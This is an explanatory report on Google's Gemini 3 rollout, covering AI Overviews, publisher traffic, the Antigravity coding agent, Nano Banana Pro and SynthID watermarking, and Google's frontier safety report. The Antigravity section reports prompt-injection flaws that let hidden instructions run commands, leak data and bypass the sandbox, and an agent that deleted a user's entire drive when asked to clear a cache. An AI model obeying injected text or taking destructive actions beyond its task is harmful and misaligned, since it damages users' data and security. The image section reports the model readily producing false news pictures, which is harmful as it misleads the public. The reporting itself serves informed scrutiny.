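Gemini 3 accounted for only part of this success. Its pages scored 53 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the LMArena prompts and 161 higher on Google's. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps mean raters would prefer Gemini 3's pages about 58% and 72% of the time, respectively. Using the full instructions instead of a minimal version raised scores on the LMArena prompts by 57 points, about as much as the new model did. The method had already become reliable before Gemini 3, which mainly made the pages better. Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed on 29% of the LMArena prompts, but neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced any output errors.

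### How Gemini 3 reached most users

| Date | Change in Google Search | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro on the AI Mode menu | US subscribers |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash as AI Mode's default | All AI Mode users |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro on the AI Mode menu | Everyone in the US |
| About 20 January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro for some complex AI Overviews | Subscribers worldwide, in English |
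| 27 January 2026 | Gemini 3 as AI Overviews' default | All AI Overviews users |

Most people who used AI Mode thus first encountered Gemini 3 through Flash, which Google said could handle complicated questions at the speed people expect from Search. The January change reached far more people, because AI Overviews appear automatically. Google's *Just ask anything* announced both this change and the ability to ask follow-up questions from an Overview in AI Mode. It names the new default only as "Gemini 3", which could mean Pro, Flash or a version made for Search, so tests of AI Overviews can't be treated as tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

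Google's audience figures are hard to compare. Search Engine Journal reported in January that AI Overviews reached over one billion users, but according to Xu and colleagues, Google had already claimed more than two billion in July 2025. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical answers from October, gives 2.5 billion a month. None of these figures measures how many people read the summaries or wanted them. In May 2026 Google combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single AI search experience.

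### Accuracy before and after the change of model

At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested AI Overviews before and after the January change. It typed questions from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that SimpleQA Verified is based on, into Google and recorded the Overviews and the passages they cited. One language model compared each Overview with the correct answer, and another checked every claim against the cited passages. Oumi's staff checked a small sample of these judgements by hand.

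The Decoder reports that the share of correct Overviews rose from 85% in October, with Gemini 2, to 91% in February, with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported:

- October: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%
- February: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

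Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Users got the right answer more often but were less likely to be able to confirm all of it by following the links.

A six-point rise across thousands of questions is unlikely to be luck. Gemini 3 is the obvious explanation, but Google could also have changed how it finds pages during those four months, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes. The fall in support is harder to interpret because one unsupported sentence fails an entire Overview, so longer answers would fail more often even if each sentence were as reliable as before. Oumi also had to assume that Gemini had used only the cited passages, though it may have drawn on the rest of the page or other sources.

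Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It said SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for, and that it preferred its own SimpleQA Verified. Oumi answered that Gemini models score within about three points on the two sets. Errors in the answer key would also affect both rounds, so they do not easily explain the improvement. Google's point about ordinary searches is stronger, because OpenAI chose the questions to be difficult. Some news reports multiplied the 9% error rate on those questions by all of Google's traffic, which does not give a valid count of its daily mistakes.

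Xu and colleagues audited Overviews for searches that were popular at the time, comparing them with the full text of the cited pages. Of 98,020 separate claims, 11.0% lacked support. The sources conflicted with 4.1% of all claims, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not mention the other 7.0%. Oumi had found about a third of claims unsupported. The difference probably comes from both the choice of questions and Oumi's stricter comparison with short passages, so neither figure is a general error rate. Because the audit took place entirely after the switch to Gemini 3, it cannot show whether the new model improved or worsened the Overviews.

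### Fewer clicks to other websites

Publishers' main complaint predates Gemini 3 and concerns AI Overviews, which Google launched in 2024. People who read an answer on Google have less reason to visit the site it came from. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) followed 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview about 1% of the time.

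Google said this research, from the Pew Research Center, used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One weakness is that Overviews may appear for different kinds of questions, though the difference the study found remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the search. They also collected the result pages in April, after the participants had searched, so some pages may have changed.

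A randomised experiment avoids both problems. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them install a browser extension. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw the normal page. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

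According to the revised results reported by PPC Land, on searches that triggered an Overview, people made an average of 0.62 clicks per search to outside websites when the extension hid it and 0.37 when they saw it, a drop of 39.8%. The share of searches with no such click rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks on advertisements did not change measurably. On searches that never triggered an Overview, the groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension had no other effect.

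Overviews appeared on only about 41% of searches, so the overall loss was smaller. People in the control group made 0.53 outside clicks per search on average. Without Overviews they would have made about 0.25 more on 41% of their searches, which comes to

0.53 + 0.41 × 0.25 ≈ 0.63

The loss across all searches is then about 0.10 out of 0.63, or 16%. A website that mostly answers factual questions could lose much more than one that people look up by name.

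Google has argued that the clicks that remain are "higher-quality". Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful differences in how long people stayed on the sites they visited, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they went back to the results. Participants who saw Overviews were also no more satisfied with Google than those who did not, although a survey after two weeks could miss small time savings.

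The experiment ran from 7 January to 10 February. Gemini 3 became the default during that period, but the published results do not compare the days before and after the change. The experiment is strong evidence about AI Overviews in general, but it does not show whether Gemini 3 increased the loss. The researchers also sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Those who stayed made 0.36 outside clicks per search and rated Google more than a point lower on a five-point scale, but many others left or found a way around the restriction. People who choose to use AI Mode may like it better.

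*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) also reports a drop in traffic, in this case to Wikipedia. Xu and colleagues compared English articles with versions in other languages after AI Overviews arrived in the United States, and estimate that the English articles lost about 15% of their traffic.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google on 9 December 2025, three weeks after the release of Gemini 3. The case concerns Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI, rather than Gemini 3 itself, according to the Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. The Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and whether Google's privileged access to their material puts rival AI developers at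 a disadvantage.

In June 2026 Google let publishers withdraw from its AI search features without losing their place in the ordinary results. It announced the option worldwide on the day the United Kingdom ordered it to offer such a choice, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. In July the European Commission asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they would use the option.

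The experiment gives publishers a reason to hesitate before withdrawing. If a publisher withdraws, Google can still write an Overview from other sites, and readers may still stop there. Agarwal and Sen point out that staying in brings little traffic either, since links inside Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks. They suggest making source links more prominent, and see payments to publishers as a partial remedy that would not replace direct contact with readers.

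Pressure on Google grew in October. Turkey's competition authority ordered the company to let news sites opt out of its AI features while staying in Search (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). Five French publisher groups complained to the Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google had launched in France only in July. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The French groups have not published their complaint, and their public statement contains no traffic figures.

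## Antigravity and coding agents

Google launched Antigravity, a code editor with a second workspace for directing agents, on the same day it put Gemini 3 into Search. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the editor Cursor already did similar work, and programming was where Gemini 3 Pro's benchmark results were least impressive.

### From an instruction to a finished change

Google (2025) called the two workspaces the Editor View and the Manager Surface. In the Editor View, a programmer writes code by hand while the model suggests completions. In the Manager Surface, the programmer gives several agents a task each and checks on them as they work in the background. For example, one agent can rewrite an old part of a program while another adds tests.

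Osmani follows a single task through the program. The user asks for a dark mode switch in an app's settings, with a moon icon. The app should remember the user's choice, and the agent should write tests for the new feature. The work then goes roughly like this:

1. The agent divides the job into subtasks and writes a plan.
2. It edits the project's files.
3. It runs commands in the terminal, for instance to start the app and run the tests.
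4. It opens the app in the browser to see whether the switch looks right and works.
5. It corrects what it finds wrong and repeats the checks until it judges the task finished.

Antigravity has the agent produce what Google calls Artifacts, such as the plan, a list of code changes, test results, screenshots and browser recordings, because a complete log of its work would be long and tedious to read. The user can comment on an Artifact, much as on a shared document, to ask for a lighter background or a different icon, for example. The agent then makes the change without starting again.

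ITPro's *Google blows away competition with powerful new Gemini 3 model* describes a similar demonstration by Google, in which an agent planned and coded a web app that looks up flights by number, tested it in Chrome and returned screenshots. The agent used Gemini 3, the image model Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a browser.

Artifacts save time, but the agent that did the work also produces the evidence for it. A screenshot showing the moon icon is little evidence that the app still works when the user's settings file is missing. If the agent misunderstood the request, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so someone still has to read the code for anything important.

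### The Windsurf connection

Antigravity grew out of a deal with Windsurf, a start-up that made an AI code editor. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for the company, but its exclusive right to negotiate ran out in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 11 July that Google had struck a licensing deal instead. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) put the price at about $2.4 billion. Google hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of their staff, and it licensed Windsurf's technology without taking a stake in the company.

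Google said at the time that the new staff would work on "agentic coding" at Google DeepMind, and Antigravity came out four months later. *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (Schneider, 2026), an article on Google's blog, identifies Mohan as Antigravity's lead, which confirms the link through the staff.

Google's launch post doesn't mention Windsurf's code, but *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes Antigravity as based on Windsurf. Its author had reported security flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them again in Antigravity. This would be weak evidence alone, because coding agents from different companies often have similar flaws. Together with the licence and the staff, it leaves little doubt that Google built on Windsurf's software.

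### Free, but with limits

Besides Gemini 3 Pro, the free launch version of Antigravity offered two rival models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Programmers who preferred Claude could therefore try Google's editor without switching models, and Antigravity users don't necessarily use Gemini.

Google promised "generous rate limits" on Gemini 3 Pro. A day after the launch, *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025) reported that users had already run into limits, which reset every five hours. On 5 December, Google (2025) gave paying subscribers its highest limits, still with a five-hour reset, and moved free users to a larger weekly allowance. It measured usage by the "work done", so hard tasks used more of the allowance than easy ones. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard to predict whether an agent will finish a task before reaching the limit.

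Google then tightened the limits for some paying users. In January 2026 the blogger DeepakNess described in *Antigravity limits* using up the Claude Opus 4.5 allowance after about two hours, and quoted a Google notice introducing weekly limits for all models. Google expected these to affect only "a minority of Google AI Pro users". In March, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported many complaints from Pro subscribers whose allowance had dropped to zero and who faced a wait of nearly a week. Some said they had barely used the program. Ultra subscribers had no weekly limit, but at the launch prices Smith gives, Ultra cost $250 a month and Pro $20.

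### Permissions and hidden instructions

An agent that can run commands on a computer can use them to delete files. At launch, users could require Antigravity to ask before it ran a command, let it decide when to ask, or turn on Turbo mode, in which it ran commands without asking. They could also choose whether the agent had to wait for them to approve its plan.

The convenient setting is also the risky one. An agent may run dozens of commands for one task, and a user who must approve each of them cannot leave it to work in the background, which is the point of the Manager Surface. But even very rare mistakes add up. Suppose that one command in a million destroys something valuable and that an agent runs 100 commands on each of 250 working days. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is

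1 − (1 − 0.000001)^25,000 ≈ 2.5%

That may be acceptable for a single user, but among a million such users, about 25,000 would lose something. The error rate is hypothetical because Google has not published one.

Besides making mistakes, an agent can be misled by text that strangers wrote. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the page only as information, but this training does not always work. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker can put instructions where the agent will read them but the user will not notice them. These instructions might lead a chatbot without tools to give a misleading answer, but a coding agent might also run a harmful program or send the attacker the user's files, which often include passwords for other services.

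Approval requests protect people only if they understand the command they are approving, and it is tempting to stop reading the requests after many harmless ones. A sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer, can limit the damage a command does even if nobody is watching. According to *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026), the current version of Antigravity has both permissions and a sandbox.

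Another approach is to interrupt the user only for actions with serious consequences. *Google launches cloud developer plugin for Antigravity* (Sugue, 2026) describes a plugin for managing Google's cloud services, which blocks any change that would cost money until the user approves it.

### Security flaws and deleted files

The Mainstream's *Google’s Antigravity AI coding platform faces security concerns after launch* (2025) reports that Aaron Portnoy, head of research at the security start-up Mindgard, found a serious flaw in Antigravity within 24 hours of its release. A compromised project could leave behind harmful code that ran each time Antigravity started, even after the user had closed the project. Google replied on 25 November that it had passed the report to the product team, according to Briefly's *Security researchers caution app developers about risks in using Google Antigravity*.

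Embrace The Red described five vulnerabilities the week after the launch. Some could leak a user's data, and at least one could allow hidden instructions to run commands on the user's computer. Willison (2025) relayed another researcher's report that hidden instructions could make the agent leak data and that Google had classified this as intended behaviour.

That answer is hard to defend for a product whose agents browse the web, even in a preview. Google did fix a later, broadly similar flaw after researchers disclosed it, according to the OECD's AI incident monitor. The entry, *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in Google's Antigravity AI IDE Patched* (2026), says that prompt injection could bypass Antigravity's security restrictions, including its sandbox.

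In the best-known accident, on 27 November 2025, a user asked Antigravity to clear a project's cache of temporary files, and the agent deleted the computer's entire D: drive. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* records that the user recovered little of the data, and that Google said it was aware of the report and investigating. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that Turbo mode was on, so the agent did not need approval for the command. In its next message, the agent apologized and suggested trying recovery software.

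The user had chosen the setting, but a program can still make exceptions for commands that erase a drive. Two days before the accident, Osmani wrote that the Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, already asked for confirmation before destructive actions.

In July 2026 another user reported in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, that an Antigravity agent had wiped the main drive of a Windows laptop. Both accounts come from the users themselves, and two are too few to show how often such losses happen.

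### What developers chose

Many programmers could use Gemini 3 Pro without changing editors, because products such as Cursor and Replit added it. Smith quotes early results from two other companies. GitHub found it 35% more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro at resolving software problems, and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reported that it solved over 50% more benchmark tasks. Like Google's own tests, these figures show a large improvement over the previous model, but they include no comparison with Claude or GPT-5.1, the alternatives most programmers were considering.

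Benchmarks are also a poor guide to Antigravity as a product, because testers mostly ran Gemini 3 Pro in other agent software. Controlled comparisons of complete coding products are rare. The best evidence on how Antigravity did against its rivals comes from two JetBrains surveys of the tools professional developers use at work. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) had over 10,000 respondents, and *AI Coding Agents* (2026) had over 15,000.

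| Tool | Used at work, January 2026 | Used at work, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

In January, 6% of developers used Antigravity at work, a strong start for a two-month-old product and twice the share of Codex. Antigravity's share then stopped growing, while Claude Code's more than doubled and Codex's grew fivefold. Lack of publicity doesn't explain this, because the share of developers who had heard of Antigravity rose from 29% to 47%. Among developers who had heard of each product, the proportion using it at work fell from about 21% to 13% for Antigravity and rose from 11% to 25% for Codex.

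With samples this large, chance alone would rarely move a 6% share by more than about 0.6 points, or somewhat more after accounting for the weighting of the answers. The lack of growth is therefore probably real, although the two surveys used different weighting. JetBrains sells its own AI coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious reason to favour Claude Code over Antigravity.

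The surveys do not explain why developers who knew about Antigravity did not use it. The usage limits and the security reports may have put some off. Claude Code's users were also unusually loyal. In January, 91% said they were satisfied, and JetBrains found no other tool that scored higher for satisfaction and willingness to recommend.

India was an exception to the flat trend. The share of developers there who used Antigravity at work rose from 10% to 15%, about level with Cursor.

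In January, 8% of developers used Gemini's chatbot for coding at work, compared with 28% for ChatGPT and 7% for Claude's chatbot.

### Antigravity after its first year

Version 2.0 of Antigravity turned the Manager Surface into a separate application for macOS, Windows and Linux that can run several agents at once and start tasks on a schedule, according to a tutorial by Google. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* explains that Google now offers the different workspaces as separate products. There is also a command-line version for people who, like many Claude Code users, prefer to work in the terminal. The change made Antigravity less like a conventional code editor and more like a tool for managing agents.

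Li (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* that Google built Antigravity into the app on 13 October 2026. Antigravity's number of daily users has grown by more than 60% since October, according to Bug.hr's *Googleov Antigravity dosegnuo pet milijuna tjedno aktivnih korisnika*.

In early December Mohan announced that Antigravity had passed 5 million weekly users. IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity周活跃用户突破500万，官方将为所有用户重置Gemini额度* (2026) reports that Google celebrated by resetting every user's Gemini allowance. Free users now get Gemini 4 Hydrogen, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon require a Pro subscription or higher.

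This growth came after JetBrains finished its second survey, so Antigravity's share among professionals may now be higher than 6%. But Google's total is not directly comparable with JetBrains' figure, because it can include students and hobbyists, and perhaps people who reach Antigravity through the Gemini app, while JetBrains counted only professional developers who used it at work.

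## Nano Banana Pro and checking images with SynthID

On 20 November 2025, two days after Antigravity, Google released Nano Banana Pro, its image model based on Gemini 3 Pro. Testers soon used it to make convincing fake news pictures. On the day of the release, Google also let Gemini app users check whether an image came from its own AI. The check looks for SynthID, an invisible watermark, and is much better at identifying Google's images than at showing that a photograph is genuine.

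### What the image model could do

Earlier image generators often garbled words, but Nano Banana Pro can put a slogan or a long paragraph into a picture, in several languages. In one of Google's examples, a user asks it to translate the English text on three drinks cans into Korean and leave everything else unchanged.

The model can also use Google Search, for instance to put current weather or recipe steps into an infographic, though the finished image may not show where the information came from. According to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, the model makes up to two intermediate images to refine the composition before producing the final one.

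Users can give the model up to 14 images to combine. According to the limits Willison quotes, these can include up to six pictures of objects and up to five of people whose appearance should stay the same. One of Google's demonstrations puts five people and a dog into a single fashion photograph.

At launch, developers paid $0.134 for an image of 1,024 × 1,024 or 2,048 × 2,048 pixels and $0.24 for one of 4,096 × 4,096. Each input image cost another $0.0011, so a 2,048-pixel picture made from 14 photographs cost

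14 × $0.0011 + $0.134 ≈ $0.15

PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) reports that free users of the Gemini app could generate up to two images a day with Nano Banana Pro. After that, the app switched them to the original Nano Banana, which Google had built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In late 2025, Nano Banana Pro ranked first on both of Artificial Analysis's image leaderboards, for making images from text and for editing them. Google's own human raters also preferred it to OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 and three other models on every task. It led GPT-Image 1 by 48 points at rendering text, which on the usual Elo scale means raters would prefer its images about 57% of the time. It led the original Nano Banana by 106 points at making infographics, which implies a preference rate of about 65%.

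### How easily it made false news pictures

NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested the model within two weeks of its release. Its analysts chose 30 false claims that had spread in October and November (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025, *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*). Five came from Russian influence operations, and the rest were split evenly among health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East and major brands. The analysts turned each claim into a short prompt.

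Nano Banana Pro made an image for all 30 on the first attempt. One showed a Russian passport for the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and another showed a CNN report that a study had proved vaccines cause autism. In three cases the model added believable details that were not in the prompt, such as the name of the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel in a fake post by her. Chomnalez and Rubinson think it had probably looked her up. The model's legible text and access to search make it useful for infographics, but they also make a false news broadcast more convincing.

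If the model had normally refused 10% of such prompts, the chance of it producing 30 images in a row would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Its refusal rate for claims like these was therefore probably below 10%. But NewsGuard picked claims that suited pictures, and it did not measure whether the images fooled anyone. It did not run the same prompts on other generators either, though it noted that OpenAI says it designed its video generator Sora to block living public figures who have not consented, while Nano Banana Pro complied with all nine prompts involving public figures.

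The Verge had a similar experience with the free version. *Google's Nano Banana Pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel* describes asking the model for images of an airplane flying into the twin towers and of a gunman hidden in the bushes of Dealey Plaza, where President Kennedy was shot. The model made both, as cartoons and as realistic photographs.

Google's rules forbid using its AI to mislead people about elections or health. When NewsGuard asked for comment, Google requested the images but did not comment after receiving them. A ban on all such pictures would also stop people who might have a good reason to make them, such as a history teacher illustrating an assassination. A watermark avoids that problem because it labels an image whatever its purpose, but it helps only if someone checks for it.

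### How SynthID marks an image

Google puts a SynthID watermark into every image its AI tools make. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. The encoder adds the watermark to a finished image by changing its pixels. The decoder computes a score for how strongly an image appears to contain the watermark. The encoder works on images from any model, so Google can use one system for all its image generators. The drawback is that the watermark slightly alters every picture.

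Training has to produce a mark that people cannot see but the decoder can find, even after someone has cropped or compressed the image. Let x be an image, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a randomly chosen everyday edit. The training adjusts f and g to make the average of this sum as small as possible:

error(g(τ(f(x))), "marked") + error(g(τ(x)), "unmarked")

It must also keep the visible difference between x and f(x) below a set limit. The sum grows when the decoder misses a mark in an edited image or finds one in an image that has none.

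These aims conflict. A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see. SynthID can also carry a hidden message, such as one identifying the company whose model made the image, but longer messages are harder to recover. Logos and nearly uniform pictures are especially hard to watermark because they offer few places to hide a mark. Among the rival systems Gowal and colleagues tested, StegaStamp's marks survived added noise almost perfectly but left the most visible flaws.

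Google must also decide how high a score counts as a detection. A low threshold catches more marks and raises more false alarms. The researchers' method compares the image's score with those of n images known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that scored at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked images scored at least as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A system that reports a mark only when p is 0.1% or less will falsely flag at most one unmarked image in 1,000 on average, provided uploaded images resemble the ones used for comparison. That is still up to 1,000 in every million. The system can also make a similar comparison with marked images, and it can give no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

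Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit, with the false alarm rate set at 0.1%. It found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the edits varied at random and 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. The next best system found 90.62% and 83.37%. SynthID-O's lowest detection rate was 98.06%, when several strong edits were combined.

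These are Google's own results, and they cover ordinary editing. Someone trying to remove a mark may use stronger methods. The researchers consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

### The check in the Gemini app

A user uploads an image to the Gemini app and asks, for example, "Was this created with Google AI?" Kohli and Richardson (2025) explain in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini looks for the SynthID watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write the reply. In December, Google extended the check to videos of up to 90 seconds. Google says the reply for a video can specify which part carries the watermark, such as ten seconds of the soundtrack but none of the pictures.

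A positive result means that a Google model probably made or edited the image, but the scene may still be real. For example, if a newspaper brightens a genuine photograph with Nano Banana Pro, the new version carries the mark.

Gemini's "own reasoning" is less reliable than the watermark. If the check finds no watermark, the model may still comment on whether the picture looks real, and a user could mistake this for the detector's result. Chatbots are often wrong about whether pictures are real. When the fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked several of them about an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight, most identified it as real. Full Fact's trial recorded 39 major errors of various kinds in five months, but it covered chatbots in general and does not give an error rate for Gemini's image check.

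### How little a negative result tells the user

An image without a SynthID watermark may be a real photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or an image that lost its watermark through heavy editing. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Ask Google Gemini Whether an Image is AI-Generated* (2025) noted at launch that Gemini's answer depends on the watermark being present.

Suppose a user checks 2,000 images, of which 1,000 are genuine and 1,000 are AI-generated. Only 20% of the AI images come from generators with SynthID, and the detector finds 99% of those marks. It therefore identifies 198 AI images and misses 802. Ignoring the occasional false alarm, 1,802 images get a negative result, and the share of them that are AI-generated is

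802 / (802 + 1,000) ≈ 44.5%

Before the check, the chance that any one of these images was AI-generated was 50%. The negative result has lowered it by less than six percentage points. A perfect detector would barely help, because 800 of the 802 missed images never had a mark. What matters most is how many generators use SynthID:

| AI images that carry SynthID (hypothetical) | AI images missed, out of 1,000 | Chance that an image with a negative result is AI-generated |
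|---|---|---|
| 20% | 802 | 44.5% |
| 50% | 505 | 33.6% |
| 80% | 208 | 17.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 1.0% |

Deliberate fakes are probably nearer the top of the table than AI images in general, because someone who plans to deceive people can choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

A positive result is much more informative in this example. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would correctly flag 198 images and wrongly flag about one of the 1,000 genuine photographs. False alarms matter more when AI images are rare. If only 10 of 1,000 images were AI-generated and two of those carried SynthID, the user could expect about two correct detections and one false alarm.

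### Visible marks and signed records of origin

Google also puts a visible mark, the Gemini sparkle, on images made by free users and Pro subscribers. It leaves the sparkle off images made by Ultra subscribers or in AI Studio, because professionals often need a clean picture. Viewers can recognise the sparkle without software, but Chomnalez and Rubinson found it easy to crop out.

Content credentials are a third way to label an image. They are records attached to the image file that can list the tool that made the image and any later edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The company behind the tool signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether somebody has tampered with it since. In the week of the launch, Google began adding these records to Nano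 Banana Pro images from the Gemini app, Vertex AI and Google Ads.

The record is more detailed than a watermark but easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploading, resizing, converting or screenshotting an image can remove the record. SynthID is in the pixels and survives many of these changes, so both companies now use the two methods together.

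Content credentials can also support a claim that a photograph is real, which SynthID cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 adds them to pictures taken with its camera. In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* announced that the Gemini app would start reading them, so users could see whether a picture was an unaltered original from a camera. The credentials are good evidence about the file, but a photographer can stage a scene. Many genuine photographs have no credentials, because the camera did not add them or a website removed them.

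### Wider use in 2026

SynthID spread quickly after Nano Banana Pro. Google had marked 20 billion items by November 2025 and more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026. NVIDIA was already a partner in 2025, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. OpenAI adopted the watermark on 19 May 2026 for images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and extended it to audio in July. The South Korean company Kakao also uses it, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as a future partner. OpenAI's decision matters most for the calculation above, because ChatGPT is one of the main alternatives to Google's image tools.

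Google opened a separate website, SynthID Detector, to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Journalists and researchers had been testing it since May 2025. The site checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle over a million requests a day.

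*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the site's statement that "This is not a general AI detector". According to the site's instructions, heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate, the detector very occasionally flags an unmarked file, and no signal is completely robust. The instructions give no error rates. Constantin relays a report that people can strip the watermark in some cases. The near-perfect scores in Google's 2025 paper are therefore a poor guide to how well SynthID withstands deliberate attempts to remove it.

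Google bans automated bulk checks on the site. The ban makes the site less useful to anyone with thousands of pictures to sort, but it also protects the watermark, because an attacker with unlimited checks could keep altering an image until the detector stopped finding the mark. Businesses that need to check many files can apply to use a separate Google Cloud service, which Google introduced in May with a small group of partners. That service also looks for images from other popular models.

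Other companies still have their own systems. Meta's checker covers images from its own generator, but Reuters found in July that the checker missed some of these images after they were cropped. OpenAI's checking page looks for both SynthID and content credentials. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive about where the image came from.

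## Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's tests for severe dangers, such as whether the model could help with biological weapons or attacks on vital infrastructure. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the levels at which it would need stronger safeguards, and approved its release.

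### How Google reaches a decision

Google follows its own published rules, the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). They cover four kinds of severe risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Google also has an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

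The work starts with threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI model to do great harm. For cyberattacks, Google's researchers examined at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and attacks on infrastructure. They divided each attack into seven phases, had experts estimate the cost of each phase, and judged how much of the work AI could foreseeably take over.

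Google derives a Critical Capability Level (CCL) from such scenarios. A CCL is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could, without safeguards, raise the risk of severe harm. Google tests models for these abilities and sets an alert threshold on the tests that is lower than the CCL. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), a model that reaches this threshold may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

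Under the rules, a model below every CCL poses an acceptable risk, and Google may release it. If a model crosses an alert threshold, experts examine how close it is to the CCL, and Google prepares a response plan. A model at a CCL needs a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and an internal body must approve that case before release. If competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, Google may count that in the model's favour, because releasing another then adds little risk.

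Google calls its CBRN verdict a "holistic, expert-led decision", and no score determines it automatically. Google also acknowledges in its framework that assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

| Area | What a model at the lowest CCL could do | Did Gemini 3 Pro cross the alert threshold? | Did it reach the CCL? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | No |
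| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes | No |
| Manipulation | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | No | No |
| AI research | Replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, or substantially speed up AI progress | No | No |
| Misalignment | Evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | No threshold given | No |

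Outside groups, unnamed in the report, ran their own tests in all five areas on a slightly earlier version of the model. Google ran its usual capability benchmarks on the final version, found no material change and concluded that the earlier results still held. That conclusion is reasonable for knowledge and skill but less convincing for behaviour such as deception, because late training could change how a model behaves without changing its benchmark scores.

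### The change to version 3 of the framework

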